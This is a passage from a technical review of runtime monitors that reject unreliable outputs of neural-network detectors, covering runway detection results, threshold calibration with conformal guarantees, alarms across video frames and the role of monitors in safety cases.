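One alarm is enough to reject an image, so the order of the monitors doesn't affect which images the system rejects. This order does save computation, because the detector never runs on images that either of the first two monitors rejects. The order also affects a chart of the sequence, which shows an error that both the ODD monitor and the box monitor would catch as a success for the ODD monitor.

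### Results on ordinary images

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, with exactly one runway in each image. Some images lay outside the approach cone. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images, but its reported recall of 0.781 implies that it missed the runway in 21.9%. The discrepancy is too small to change the comparisons below.

Dario and colleagues report the first three columns of figures in the next table. The last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

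| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
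| Input and box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors have similar safety gains, but these gains mean little without a comparison with random rejection, which the paper does not make. The detector is wrong on about 20.2% of images, so about the same share of random rejections would be errors. The ODD monitor rejected about 450 images, of which 102 were errors. Rejecting the same number at random would catch about 92, and that count would typically vary by about 8. The input monitor caught 91 errors, where random rejection would catch 85, so neither monitor was clearly better than chance. The box monitor did clearly better, catching about 88 errors in 234 rejections, where random rejection would catch 47.

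Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The residual hazard fell by almost half, mainly because the system accepted far fewer answers. The error rate among accepted answers fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and the system lost 39% of the detector's correct answers. The ODD and box monitors alone gave an error rate of 17.6%, so the input monitor rejected another 13% of the images without making the remaining answers more reliable.

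This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the design's limits. The availability cost includes correct answers from outside the approach cone, which the designers never intended to use. But the other results also hold for images inside the cone. The detector was wrong on 19.6% of those images, and these errors made up 19% of the input monitor's further rejections and 39% of the box monitor's.

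The difference between images inside and outside the cone was small. In the drone flights by Torens and colleagues, by contrast, the detector did much better inside its ODD than outside it, but several of those flights went far beyond the ODD's limits. The approach cone describes where an aircraft should be when it lands, and a detector's performance doesn't necessarily drop at the cone's edge.

The system might still be usable with 41% of images rejected if the rejections were scattered through an approach, because the aircraft could rely on the frames in between. If the rejections all fell on a few approaches, the aircraft would have to abandon those landings. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it treats each image independently. Torens and colleagues propose showing the pilot how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds, which would at least reveal a long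 run of rejections.

### Results on damaged images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images by changing the brightness, defocusing the image, or adding frosted blur, fog, or Gaussian noise (random changes to the pixel values). Each of the five alterations had three levels of severity, which gave 15 sets of 2,212 images. The ODD monitor could not detect the alterations because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The table shows seven of the 15 sets.

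| Damage | Error rate without a monitor | Input monitor: safety gain | Input monitor: availability cost | Box monitor: safety gain | Box monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Strong brightness change | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
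| Strong defocus | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Mild noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

In six of the 15 sets, the input monitor removed all of the hazard by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. This is sensible for strong noise, when most of the detector's answers are wrong, but wasteful for mild noise, when 68% are right. The monitor also failed on medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the detector's error rate. It rejected only 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged ones.

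Every image in a set has the same kind of damage, so an input monitor can do little to separate the errors in that set from the correct answers. It is meant to separate damaged images from ordinary ones, and how much this helps depends on how common damage is. If half of all images had strong noise and the rest were ordinary, these results imply that the input monitor would catch 84% of the detector's errors, and 72% of the answers it rejected would be errors. If only one image in 100 had strong noise, those figures would fall to 23% and 25%.

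Dario and colleagues argue that high rejection rates on damaged images are acceptable because such damage is rare in practice. But the monitor also rejects 19% of ordinary images, and when damage is rare, ordinary images account for nearly all of its rejections. A stricter definition of "extreme" would reject fewer of them, perhaps with little loss in detecting strong noise or defocus.

The box monitor caught far fewer errors on damaged images than the input monitor did, but on some of them a larger share of its rejections were errors. Under strong fog, 47% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 29% of all images. Under noise, it did worse than chance. With the strongest noise, it caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct answers. Only 36% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 82% of all images.

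A likely explanation is that when noise makes the detector miss the runway completely, the box monitor has no logits to check, so the image passes. If the detector still finds the runway, the noise may have changed the logits enough for the monitor to reject a correct answer. The detector outputs only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.695, which makes it more likely to output none on a noisy image. Dario and colleagues do not report how many images produced no box, so this explanation is an inference.

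### Rejecting empty answers

A much simpler monitor, one that rejects any answer without a box, would catch these errors. It would never discard a correct answer, because every test image contains one runway.

Judging by the detector's precision and recall, this rule would be useful even on undamaged images. In every 100 images, a recall of 0.781 means the detector finds about 78 runways and misses 22, and a precision of 0.869 means it also draws about 12 wrong boxes. At most 12 of the 22 images with a missed runway can contain a wrong box, so at least 10 have no box. The rule would therefore have a safety gain of about 0.10 or more with no availability cost, while all three monitors together achieved 0.097 at a cost of 0.311. If the detector missed runways in only 20.2% of images, matching the reported error rate, the rule's gain would still be at least 0.08.

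The detector's error rate combines missing boxes and wrong boxes. When a landing system receives no box, it has no runway position and can switch to another source of guidance without any monitor. A wrong box is more dangerous because it looks like a valid answer. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show whether the box monitor catches wrong boxes.

### Do the monitors complement each other?

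The combined safety gain of the three kinds of monitor nearly matches the sum of their separate gains, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that the monitors are complementary. On ordinary images, the separate gains add up to 0.127 and the combined gain is 0.097, or 76% of that sum. Three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would together achieve about 85% of the sum of their separate gains. A nearly additive gain therefore shows that monitors mostly catch different errors, which random monitors also do.

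A better test is whether a monitor finds errors more often than chance among the images that the others accept. The box monitor passes this test on ordinary images. The detector was wrong on 19.5% of the images that the ODD and input monitors accepted, but on 39% of those that the box monitor then rejected. The input monitor fails the test on ordinary images. The damaged images are better evidence for the researchers' claim, since the input monitor rejected noisy images that the box monitor accepted. The two monitors can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses in a system that receives both kinds of image.

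The experiment provides little evidence about internal monitors, because the box monitor reads logits. It may partly duplicate a confidence check, since YOLO computes its confidence scores from the same logits. Dario and colleagues did not compare it with a monitor that uses confidence directly, such as one that raises the detector's cutoff from 0.695 to 0.8. They also tested only one small detector on synthetic images, and they acknowledge that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

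Another natural comparison would be a check on whether the parts of an answer agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a model that estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from runway images, and the uncertainty of its predictions. The system rejects faulty outputs using an adapted form of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can calculate its position and test whether all the signals agree with it. Runway images offer similar redundancy. The four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates, but six numbers are enough to describe the aircraft's position and orientation. If the model puts one corner in the wrong place, there may be no position from which all four corners would appear where the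 model put them.

### Learned monitors inside a driving domain

Random rejection was also a strong competitor in a study of car cameras. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to predict when a large YOLOv5 detector would miss an object. The monitors used the weather, road type, time of day and simple image properties such as brightness and contrast. The researchers' own monitor applied fuzzy rules, which let a scene belong partly to several groups of conditions. People can read these rules, and the researchers also used them to write an ODD that excluded conditions in which the detector seemed unreliable.

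They then assumed a perfect ODD monitor was already in place, so they removed the 13% of test images outside the ODD and tested the other monitors on the rest. The last column is again calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 47% |
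| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 48% |
| Small neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 55% |

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which should be the same in every row, but the sum varies from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between rows mean little. The naive Bayes classifier and the decision tree did about as well as the random monitor, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge. The fuzzy rules were more selective but caught only about 4% of the errors. The researchers attribute this low gain to the ODD, which they say left little for a monitor to improve. This explanation is hard to accept because the detector still missed something in at least 40% of images inside the domain.

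Salvi and colleagues also counted only the most dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car directly ahead. The test had roughly a dozen of these. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The small neural network caught most, but it also rejected correct answers on 77% of images. There were too few cases to rank the monitors reliably, but the results don't support the paper's claim that the fuzzy monitor protects against this hazard.

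### Requiring two alarms instead of one

Engineers can also require two monitors to both raise an alarm before the system rejects an answer. This gives fewer false alarms than rejecting on either alarm, but it misses every error that only one monitor detects. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of errors and reject 20% of correct answers, independently of each other. Rejecting on either alarm catches 96% of errors and rejects 36% of correct answers, while requiring both alarms catches 64% and rejects 4%.

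*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares the two rules on robots that learn from human demonstrations. The internal monitor reads the features that the robot's network computes from its camera images. It uses two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first network's outputs on features from successful attempts. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is large on unfamiliar features. The output monitor samples many possible action sequences and measures how widely they scatter. It gives a low score when the actions fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because each may be a good choice.

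Each monitor adds up its scores over a short period before comparing the total with a threshold. Several kinds of threshold were tested, including one that varies during an attempt and one that stays constant. The table shows averages over five tasks, three in simulation and two with real robots.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varying | 91% | 35% |
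| Either score is high | Varying | 100% | 95% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

The first and last rows give the fairest comparison because their rules catch almost the same share of failures. Requiring both alarms flagged 35% of successful attempts, while accepting either flagged 57%. Römer and colleagues explain that a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and can be briefly uncertain and still succeed, but that failures tend to involve both unfamiliarity and uncertainty.

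Römer and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. The internal monitor alone scored 0.67, the output monitor alone 0.74, and the two together 0.78. Most of the improvement over the output monitor came from one task, pushing a chair, where accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. On three of the other four tasks, accuracy changed by 0.01 at most. The combination also raised its alarm later than either monitor alone, which matters if the robot could hurt someone. For such cases, they suggest acting on an alarm from either monitor and accepting more interruptions.

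*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a language model. Each test sentence names two people and mentions one of them twice, and the other is the indirect object. The internal monitor reads features extracted from the model's activations, and the second monitor is a handwritten rule that checks for the repeated name. The internal monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 1% on familiar sentences to 3% with new content and 4% with new wording. Counting an alarm only when both monitors raised one reduced the false-alarm rate to zero.

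The handwritten rule never raised a false alarm in the paper's results, so requiring a second alarm can only remove correct ones. The combination can therefore match the rule at best, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that it is strictly better than either monitor alone. The internal features had no advantage over the logits on familiar cases, since both separated them perfectly.

Requiring two alarms would not fix the runway monitors' problems either. The published combinations imply that only about 2.4% of ordinary images were rejected by both the input monitor and the box monitor. The detector was wrong on roughly 42% of those images, a slightly higher share than with the box monitor alone, but requiring both alarms would catch only 5% of the detector's errors.

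## How is the alarm threshold set, and what can be guaranteed about it?

An engineer must choose the threshold score at which a monitor raises an alarm. AUROC is not enough to make this choice, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and a deployed system uses only one. The engineer must also choose the threshold before knowing which failures the system will encounter.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, give an example of how much depends on how the threshold is chosen. They used the Mahalanobis distance to monitor a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the monitor on ordinary photographs and on photographs altered by an adversarial attack. They chose the threshold in six ways, using different images and optimising either F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) or the g-mean (the square root of the product of recall and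 the share of correct answers accepted). The AUROC was 0.848 in all six cases because the scores and the test images stayed the same.

| Images used to choose the threshold | Measure optimised | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | F1 | 97% | 45% |
| Ordinary only | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and the same attack | F1 | 91% | 32% |
| Ordinary and the same attack | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
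| Ordinary and eight other threats | F1 | 94% | 35% |
| Ordinary and eight other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

Dang and colleagues picked this case because the results varied so much, so most other cases would vary less.

### Tuning for known and unknown threats

In the full experiment, the researchers tested four scores (the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, softmax and energy) in 54 scenarios like those of Guérin and colleagues, with nine kinds of unfamiliar image, or threats, for each dataset. In each of the resulting 216 cases, they chose thresholds from four collections of labelled images:

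- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat that the monitor would face
- ordinary images and the eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

They then tested each threshold on further ordinary images and further images of the one threat.

Thresholds performed best when they were chosen using ordinary images and images of the threat the monitor would face. Adding images of the other eight threats removed this advantage, because images of the right threat then made up too small a share of the collection to affect the threshold much. The results were statistically no different from those obtained without the right threat.

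Examples of other threats were a poor substitute for examples of the actual threat. Compared with using ordinary images alone, including these examples improved the results when the researchers optimised F1 but worsened the results when they optimised the g-mean. Dang and colleagues recommend that engineers who cannot predict the threat use only ordinary images and optimise the g-mean. This approach still requires some known errors, and the experiment used the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. The analysis ranks the four approaches but doesn't give the average differences between them, so it is hard to tell how much worse the results are when an engineer doesn't know the threat.

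The threshold also depends on which measure is optimised. Before the researchers balanced the numbers of errors and correct answers, optimising F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 trials. The g-mean avoids this because it does not depend on how common errors are, but that can make it impractical for an accurate network. If a network gets 20 of 1,000 images wrong and its monitor has the rates in the fourth row of the table, the monitor would catch about 18 errors but also reject about 280 correct answers. Neither measure reflects that missing a pedestrian is worse than braking unnecessarily.

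Monitizer, the tool by Azeem and colleagues, automates the search. It tunes a monitor's settings, including the threshold, for a given network and dataset, and reports the results separately for each kind of unusual image. It can generate some of those images, for example by adding noise or blur. An engineer can set it to detect as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool then tries random settings, works through a grid of them, or follows the gradient of the objective. If the engineer names several kinds of unusual image, it shows how improving detection of one affects the others.

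This is useful when engineers know which threats to expect, but the tool cannot identify those threats for them. In one test, random search produced a monitor that detected more unfamiliar images than three others did, but it accepted only about 70% of ordinary images, fewer than the others. Its stricter threshold may explain the higher detection rate.

More recent work has tried to tune monitors without examples of the threat. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the ranking of monitors can depend on which unfamiliar images are used to tune them. They instead remove some classes from the training data, retrain the network on the rest and treat the removed classes as unfamiliar. They repeat this with different classes, find the monitor settings that work best on average, and apply them to the original network.

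Tuning on removed classes helped most for monitors with several settings. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a monitor with seven settings detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.787 when tuned on removed classes, compared with 0.518 when tuned on images of random noise. For monitors with a single setting, such as ReAct's clipping level, the tuning methods gave similar results. Tuning on removed classes requires training the network many times, and these classes represent new content better than fog or a dirty lens. The method also optimises AUROC, so the engineer still has to choose an alarm threshold.

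### A limit on false alarms

Instead of searching for a good balance, an engineer can set a limit on false alarms. Conformal calibration does this with *n* normal inputs that played no part in building the monitor. The engineer calculates their scores, sorts them and chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α. The monitor then raises an alarm when a new score is higher than the *k*-th smallest calibration score, where

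*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The rule assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent inputs from the same source meet this condition. If the new input is normal, its score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when all the scores are sorted together. It triggers an alarm only if it lands in one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* places, so the probability of a false alarm is

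(*n* + 1 − *k*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, *k* is 990. A new normal score triggers an alarm if it ranks in the top 10 of the 1,000 scores, counting itself, which happens with probability 1%. Ties can only lower this probability. At the same α, an engineer needs at least 99 calibration scores, because with fewer, *k* would exceed *n* and the monitor could never raise an alarm.

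Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that this limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, and if its highest scores are unusually low, the monitor will raise too many false alarms. For independent inputs, the true false-alarm rate follows a known beta distribution. In the example with 999 scores, this rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and a 46% chance of exceeding 1%.

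Novello and colleagues tested the theory on more than 530,000 images of house numbers. They set a limit of 10% on the false-alarm rate, drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, and measured the rate each threshold produced on the remaining images. The 53 rates followed the predicted beta distribution almost exactly.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also distinguishes a limit on the false-alarm rate that holds on average from one that probably holds for the calibration set in use. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a threshold with the stronger guarantee. With 999 scores, moving the threshold from the 990th score to the 995th gives at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%, but the monitor then catches fewer errors. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021)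 bounds the false-alarm rate at every threshold at once, so an engineer can compare thresholds on the same data without invalidating the bound.

All these guarantees fail if the new inputs come from a different source. A threshold calibrated on summer flights may produce far more false alarms in winter, even if the runway detector still works well in snow. Calibrating on the images used to build the monitor may also produce far more false alarms, because those images tend to have lower scores than new ones.

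Updating the monitor during operation can make it less reliable. Some monitors add the most unusual inputs they receive to a stored collection of unfamiliar examples. If a batch contains only normal inputs, the monitor may store some of them and then treat similar inputs as unfamiliar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that when unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, this made AUROC 0.163 lower than for the same monitor without updates, and the false-alarm rate no longer matched the chosen limit.

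The meaning of the limit also depends on which inputs the engineer counts as normal. If the calibration set contains only inputs that the network answered correctly, the limit applies to rejected correct answers. If it also contains ordinary inputs that the network got wrong, the limit applies to all rejected ordinary inputs.

The limit on false alarms does not limit missed errors in either case. A monitor that gave each input a random score would meet the 1% limit and miss 99% of errors. A good score can also miss many errors. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for normal inputs and 2 for errors. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that rejects 1% of normal inputs catches only 37% of errors.

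### A limit on missed errors

Conformal calibration can also limit missed errors, but this requires the scores of actual failures. With *m* failures, an engineer can set the threshold at their lowest score, so that the monitor raises an alarm for any score at least that high. If the next failure is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *m* + 1 scores. The monitor misses it only if its score is the lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 1/(*m* + 1). With 19 failures, this bound is 5%.

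Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. They recommend about 30 failures for a 5% limit on missed failures, because a few more than the minimum allows a threshold with fewer false alarms. They also show that, with *m* failures, any rule that uses only the order of the scores and misses at most a share ε of failures must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (*m* + 1)ε. With nine failures and a 5% limit, such a rule would raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations.

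This limit on missed errors holds whatever score the monitor uses, but a poor score causes more false alarms. The limit holds only on average. If the threshold is set at the lowest of 19 independent failure scores, the true miss rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%.

An engineer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can test it on independent failures, as with the 299 images sampled from outside an ODD. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability that the monitor catches all *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 0.05:

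*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a monitor catches all 30 failures in a test, this shows only that its miss rate is probably below about 10%. Showing that the rate is probably below 5% requires 59 failures, all of them caught. With 300 failures, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% if the monitor catches them all and about 1.6% if it misses one.

Luo and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee requires a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², or about 600 for a 5% limit. That figure comes from a general inequality that is very loose for rates near zero. With no misses, 59 failures are enough, so their method needs fewer failures than the alternative, but its advantage is smaller than they suggest. Monitizer's confidence intervals, by contrast, can be too narrow. The margin for an observed rate *p̂* is proportional to √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which is zero when the monitor misses nothing,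 even if the test contained only five failures.

The 3/*n* bound applies only to failures like those in the test. If all 300 failures happened in rain, the bound does not cover failures in snow. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly the trial looked for such effects, and engineers could do the same for missed errors. If the people labelling a test overlook a distant pedestrian, the detector's failure to find that pedestrian will not be counted.

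An engineer can set both limits, but there may be no threshold that meets both. In the example with normally distributed scores, catching 95% of errors means rejecting 36% of normal inputs. TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, had to flag over 90% of error-free frames to catch 99% of errors. More calibration data would make the estimates of these false-alarm rates more precise but could not lower the rates much, because the scores of errors and correct answers overlap.

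### Alarms over time

If a camera records ten frames a second, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about six false alarms a minute. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested systems that look for unusual events in surveillance video. With thresholds that caught 90% of the unusual frames, the systems raised a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour, out of the 36,000 frames recorded at ten frames a second.

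A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row before the system responds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours. But waiting for three would delay the response by at least 0.2 seconds, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 6 metres. The system could also miss short failures. If the monitor has an 80% chance of catching each bad frame, independently of the others, it has only a 51% chance of catching three particular frames in a row.

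But consecutive frames are not independent. A car that follows an oddly painted lorry for five seconds may get 50 false alarms from it. Suppose that after each false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of triggering another. The six false alarms a minute are then grouped into about 0.6 bursts, each lasting a second on average. Requiring three consecutive alarms removes only 19% of these bursts and leaves about one every two minutes.

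*Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses a more flexible rule. Its alarm turns on when enough frames within a short window look suspicious, even if they are not consecutive, and turns off only when the number of suspicious frames falls to a lower limit. The gap between the two limits stops the alarm from flickering. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each bad frame, the chance of an alarm within five consecutive bad frames is 94% when the rule requires any three detections, compared with 72% when it requires three in a row.

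Such rules can work well in practice. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), the false-alarm rate for fires fell from 52% to 4%, mainly because the system required a detection to persist over several frames, and partly because it checked the size and colour of each suspected fire.

Dependence between frames remains a problem under conformal calibration. Luo and colleagues point out that if an engineer takes one calibration frame from each of many drives, a single frame from a new drive can be exchangeable with them. But a 1% limit on false alarms then allows either an occasional false alarm on every drive or a constant false alarm on one drive in a hundred. In tests on two driving datasets, they found that missed warnings were not strongly correlated. They add that correlated misses would matter more to a company with a large fleet than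 to one driver.

One solution is to treat a whole drive or flight as a single calibration example and record its highest score. With 99 normal flights, setting the threshold at the highest of these scores limits the chance of any false alarm on the next normal flight to 1%. This guarantee holds however strongly the frames within a flight are correlated, as long as the flights are exchangeable. The threshold will be much higher than one set frame by frame, so the monitor will miss more errors.

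Another solution is to accumulate evidence from one frame to the next. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does this for software that follows an object through a video, using an "e-process". The monitor starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it at each frame by a factor that is large when tracking looks poor. While tracking is working, the factor must average no more than 1, whatever happened in earlier frames. If the alarm threshold is 1/α, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the video is then at most α. With α = 0.01, the threshold is 100, and a failure that doubles the value at each frame, starting from 1, would trigger an alarm after seven frames. In the paper's tests, detection could take longer on a dataset of slow-moving objects, because tracking quality declined gradually and the evidence grew slowly.

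### Monitoring the present, the recent past and the near future

Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that persistent errors matter more than single ones. Designers of critical systems try to ensure that no single error can cause an accident, so a network that is wrong in one frame is usually harmless. If it stays wrong, there is more time for something else to fail as well. They propose three monitors that work over different periods:

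- A present-time monitor checks the current input or output. It would raise an alarm if the runway detector's box lay outside the part of the image where a runway could be.
- A near-past monitor looks for patterns over recent frames, such as an oscillating output, much like a consistency check on successive frames.
- A near-future monitor extends the current trend. If the box has been drifting steadily towards the edge of the plausible area, it can raise an alarm before the box gets there.

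The near-future monitor can give warning only of gradual changes. Sudden glare from the sun would produce no trend to extend.

Kaakai and Raffi had built only the present-time monitor, so their experiment does not test their main idea, that combining time scales catches more failures. The monitor used rules to detect blurred, dark or overexposed photographs of welds in a car factory, and an independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. Depending on the kind of image damage, it caught 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong damage, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. These figures measure how well it recognised damaged images, not how well it predicted wrong decisions about the welds.

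Combining the monitors for the three time scales also adds false alarms. The runway system's three monitors together rejected 39% of the detector's correct answers. If each time scale's monitor has a 1% limit on false alarms, the combined rate could reach 3%. An engineer can keep the combined rate within 1% by giving each monitor a third of that limit, but each monitor then needs at least 299 calibration examples. Its threshold also has to be higher, so it misses more errors. For the near-past and near-future monitors, each calibration example has to be a sequence of frames, so collecting enough independent examples takes much longer.

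## What does a monitor add to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers break the main claim, such as "this aircraft can land itself safely in clear daylight", into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test result, an analysis or a design document. An independent reviewer checks the argument before deployment, and the engineers update it while the system is in service. A statistical bound on a monitor's miss rate can be part of the evidence, but it supports a claim only about the monitor, so the argument still has to connect the monitor to the harm it should prevent.

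### Where a monitor enters the argument

Most safety cases hold only inside the operational design domain (ODD), because that is where engineers gathered the evidence. Hodge and colleagues explain that the argument therefore assumes the system stays inside its ODD, which a monitor can check during operation. For example, if tests show that a runway detector is wrong on fewer than 1% of images in clear daylight, that result doesn't support any claim about landing in fog. The safety case must then include either a reason why the aircraft will never land in fog or a monitor that detects fog.

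A monitor can also reduce the risk from errors inside the ODD. To claim this, engineers have to show how many of the network's errors the monitor catches. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a detection rate and a matching false-alarm rate instead of asking for a "robust" detector. They also warn against treating recall as a measure of safety, because a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the other 1%.

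After deployment, alarms provide data about the conditions the system meets. A warehouse robot's monitor might detect a sudden lighting failure, while an agricultural robot's might detect a slow change in the robot's images as the crops grow. Engineers can respond by collecting new images, retraining the network and the monitor, or changing the ODD, but they then have to revise the safety case.

Evidence for one of these uses may be worthless for another. An ODD monitor that always enforces every limit strongly supports the assumption about operating conditions but does nothing about errors inside the ODD.

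### How much risk a monitor removes

When a monitor guards against the network's errors, the claim about risk has this form:

hazard rate = (rate of dangerous errors by the network) × P(monitor misses the error | the network has made one).

If a network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor misses 10% of such errors, the system acts on one every 10,000 kilometres. The residual hazard is this rate counted per image, and the three runway monitors together reduced it from 0.202 to 0.105.

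The second factor is a conditional probability, so engineers have to measure it on the errors the network actually makes. An invented example shows what can go wrong if they use other failures.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 95% | 5% |
| Network's error rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of errors that the monitor misses | 10% | 50% |

Suppose the engineers test the monitor on a set of failures, 5% of them in fog to match the weather on the road. The monitor misses 12% of the failures. The network errs on 0.345% of all frames, so the engineers predict that the system will accept an error on about 0.04% of frames. But 72% of the network's real errors happen in fog, where the monitor is weakest, so it misses 39% of the real errors. The system accepts an error on 0.13% of frames, more than three times the prediction.

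Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same effect in systems with two programs, or channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Some situations are difficult for any program. If one channel fails, the situation is probably a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail as well. The probability that both fail is

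*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the channels' average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities in a particular kind of situation. The covariance is positive when both channels tend to find the same situations difficult. In the fog example, it is about 0.09%, more than twice the product of the two averages. Experiments with separately developed programs have also shown that engineers cannot assume independent failures. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not justify a claim of one failure in a million.

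An internal monitor can fail together with its network in many ways, because both depend on the same camera and early layers, and engineers usually build both from the same training images. Both will miss a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the early layers. Labelling mistakes can also affect both. If labellers repeatedly mark a taxiway as a runway, the detector learns the mistake, and the monitor records the resulting activations as normal.

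Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a model from separate algorithms wrapped around it. Built-in detectors need less computation, but their performance depends closely on the model's. A separate algorithm can work independently of the model, although it may still receive the same faulty data. Littlewood and Rushby mention the 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but the accident resulted from a poor algorithm that removed spikes from sensor readings and had no diverse backup.

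Access to the network's activations can still make a monitor better, since it may detect mistakes peculiar to that network. Engineers can find out whether it does by estimating the risk separately in each kind of situation *s* and adding the results:

hazard per frame = Σ_s P(*s*) × P(error | *s*) × P(miss | error, *s*).

This correctly accounts for the difference between clear weather and fog. It can still give a wrong result if a situation such as "fog" covers both light mist, where the monitor works, and dense fog, where it doesn't.

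### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby identified a special case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly argue that its design contains no faults.

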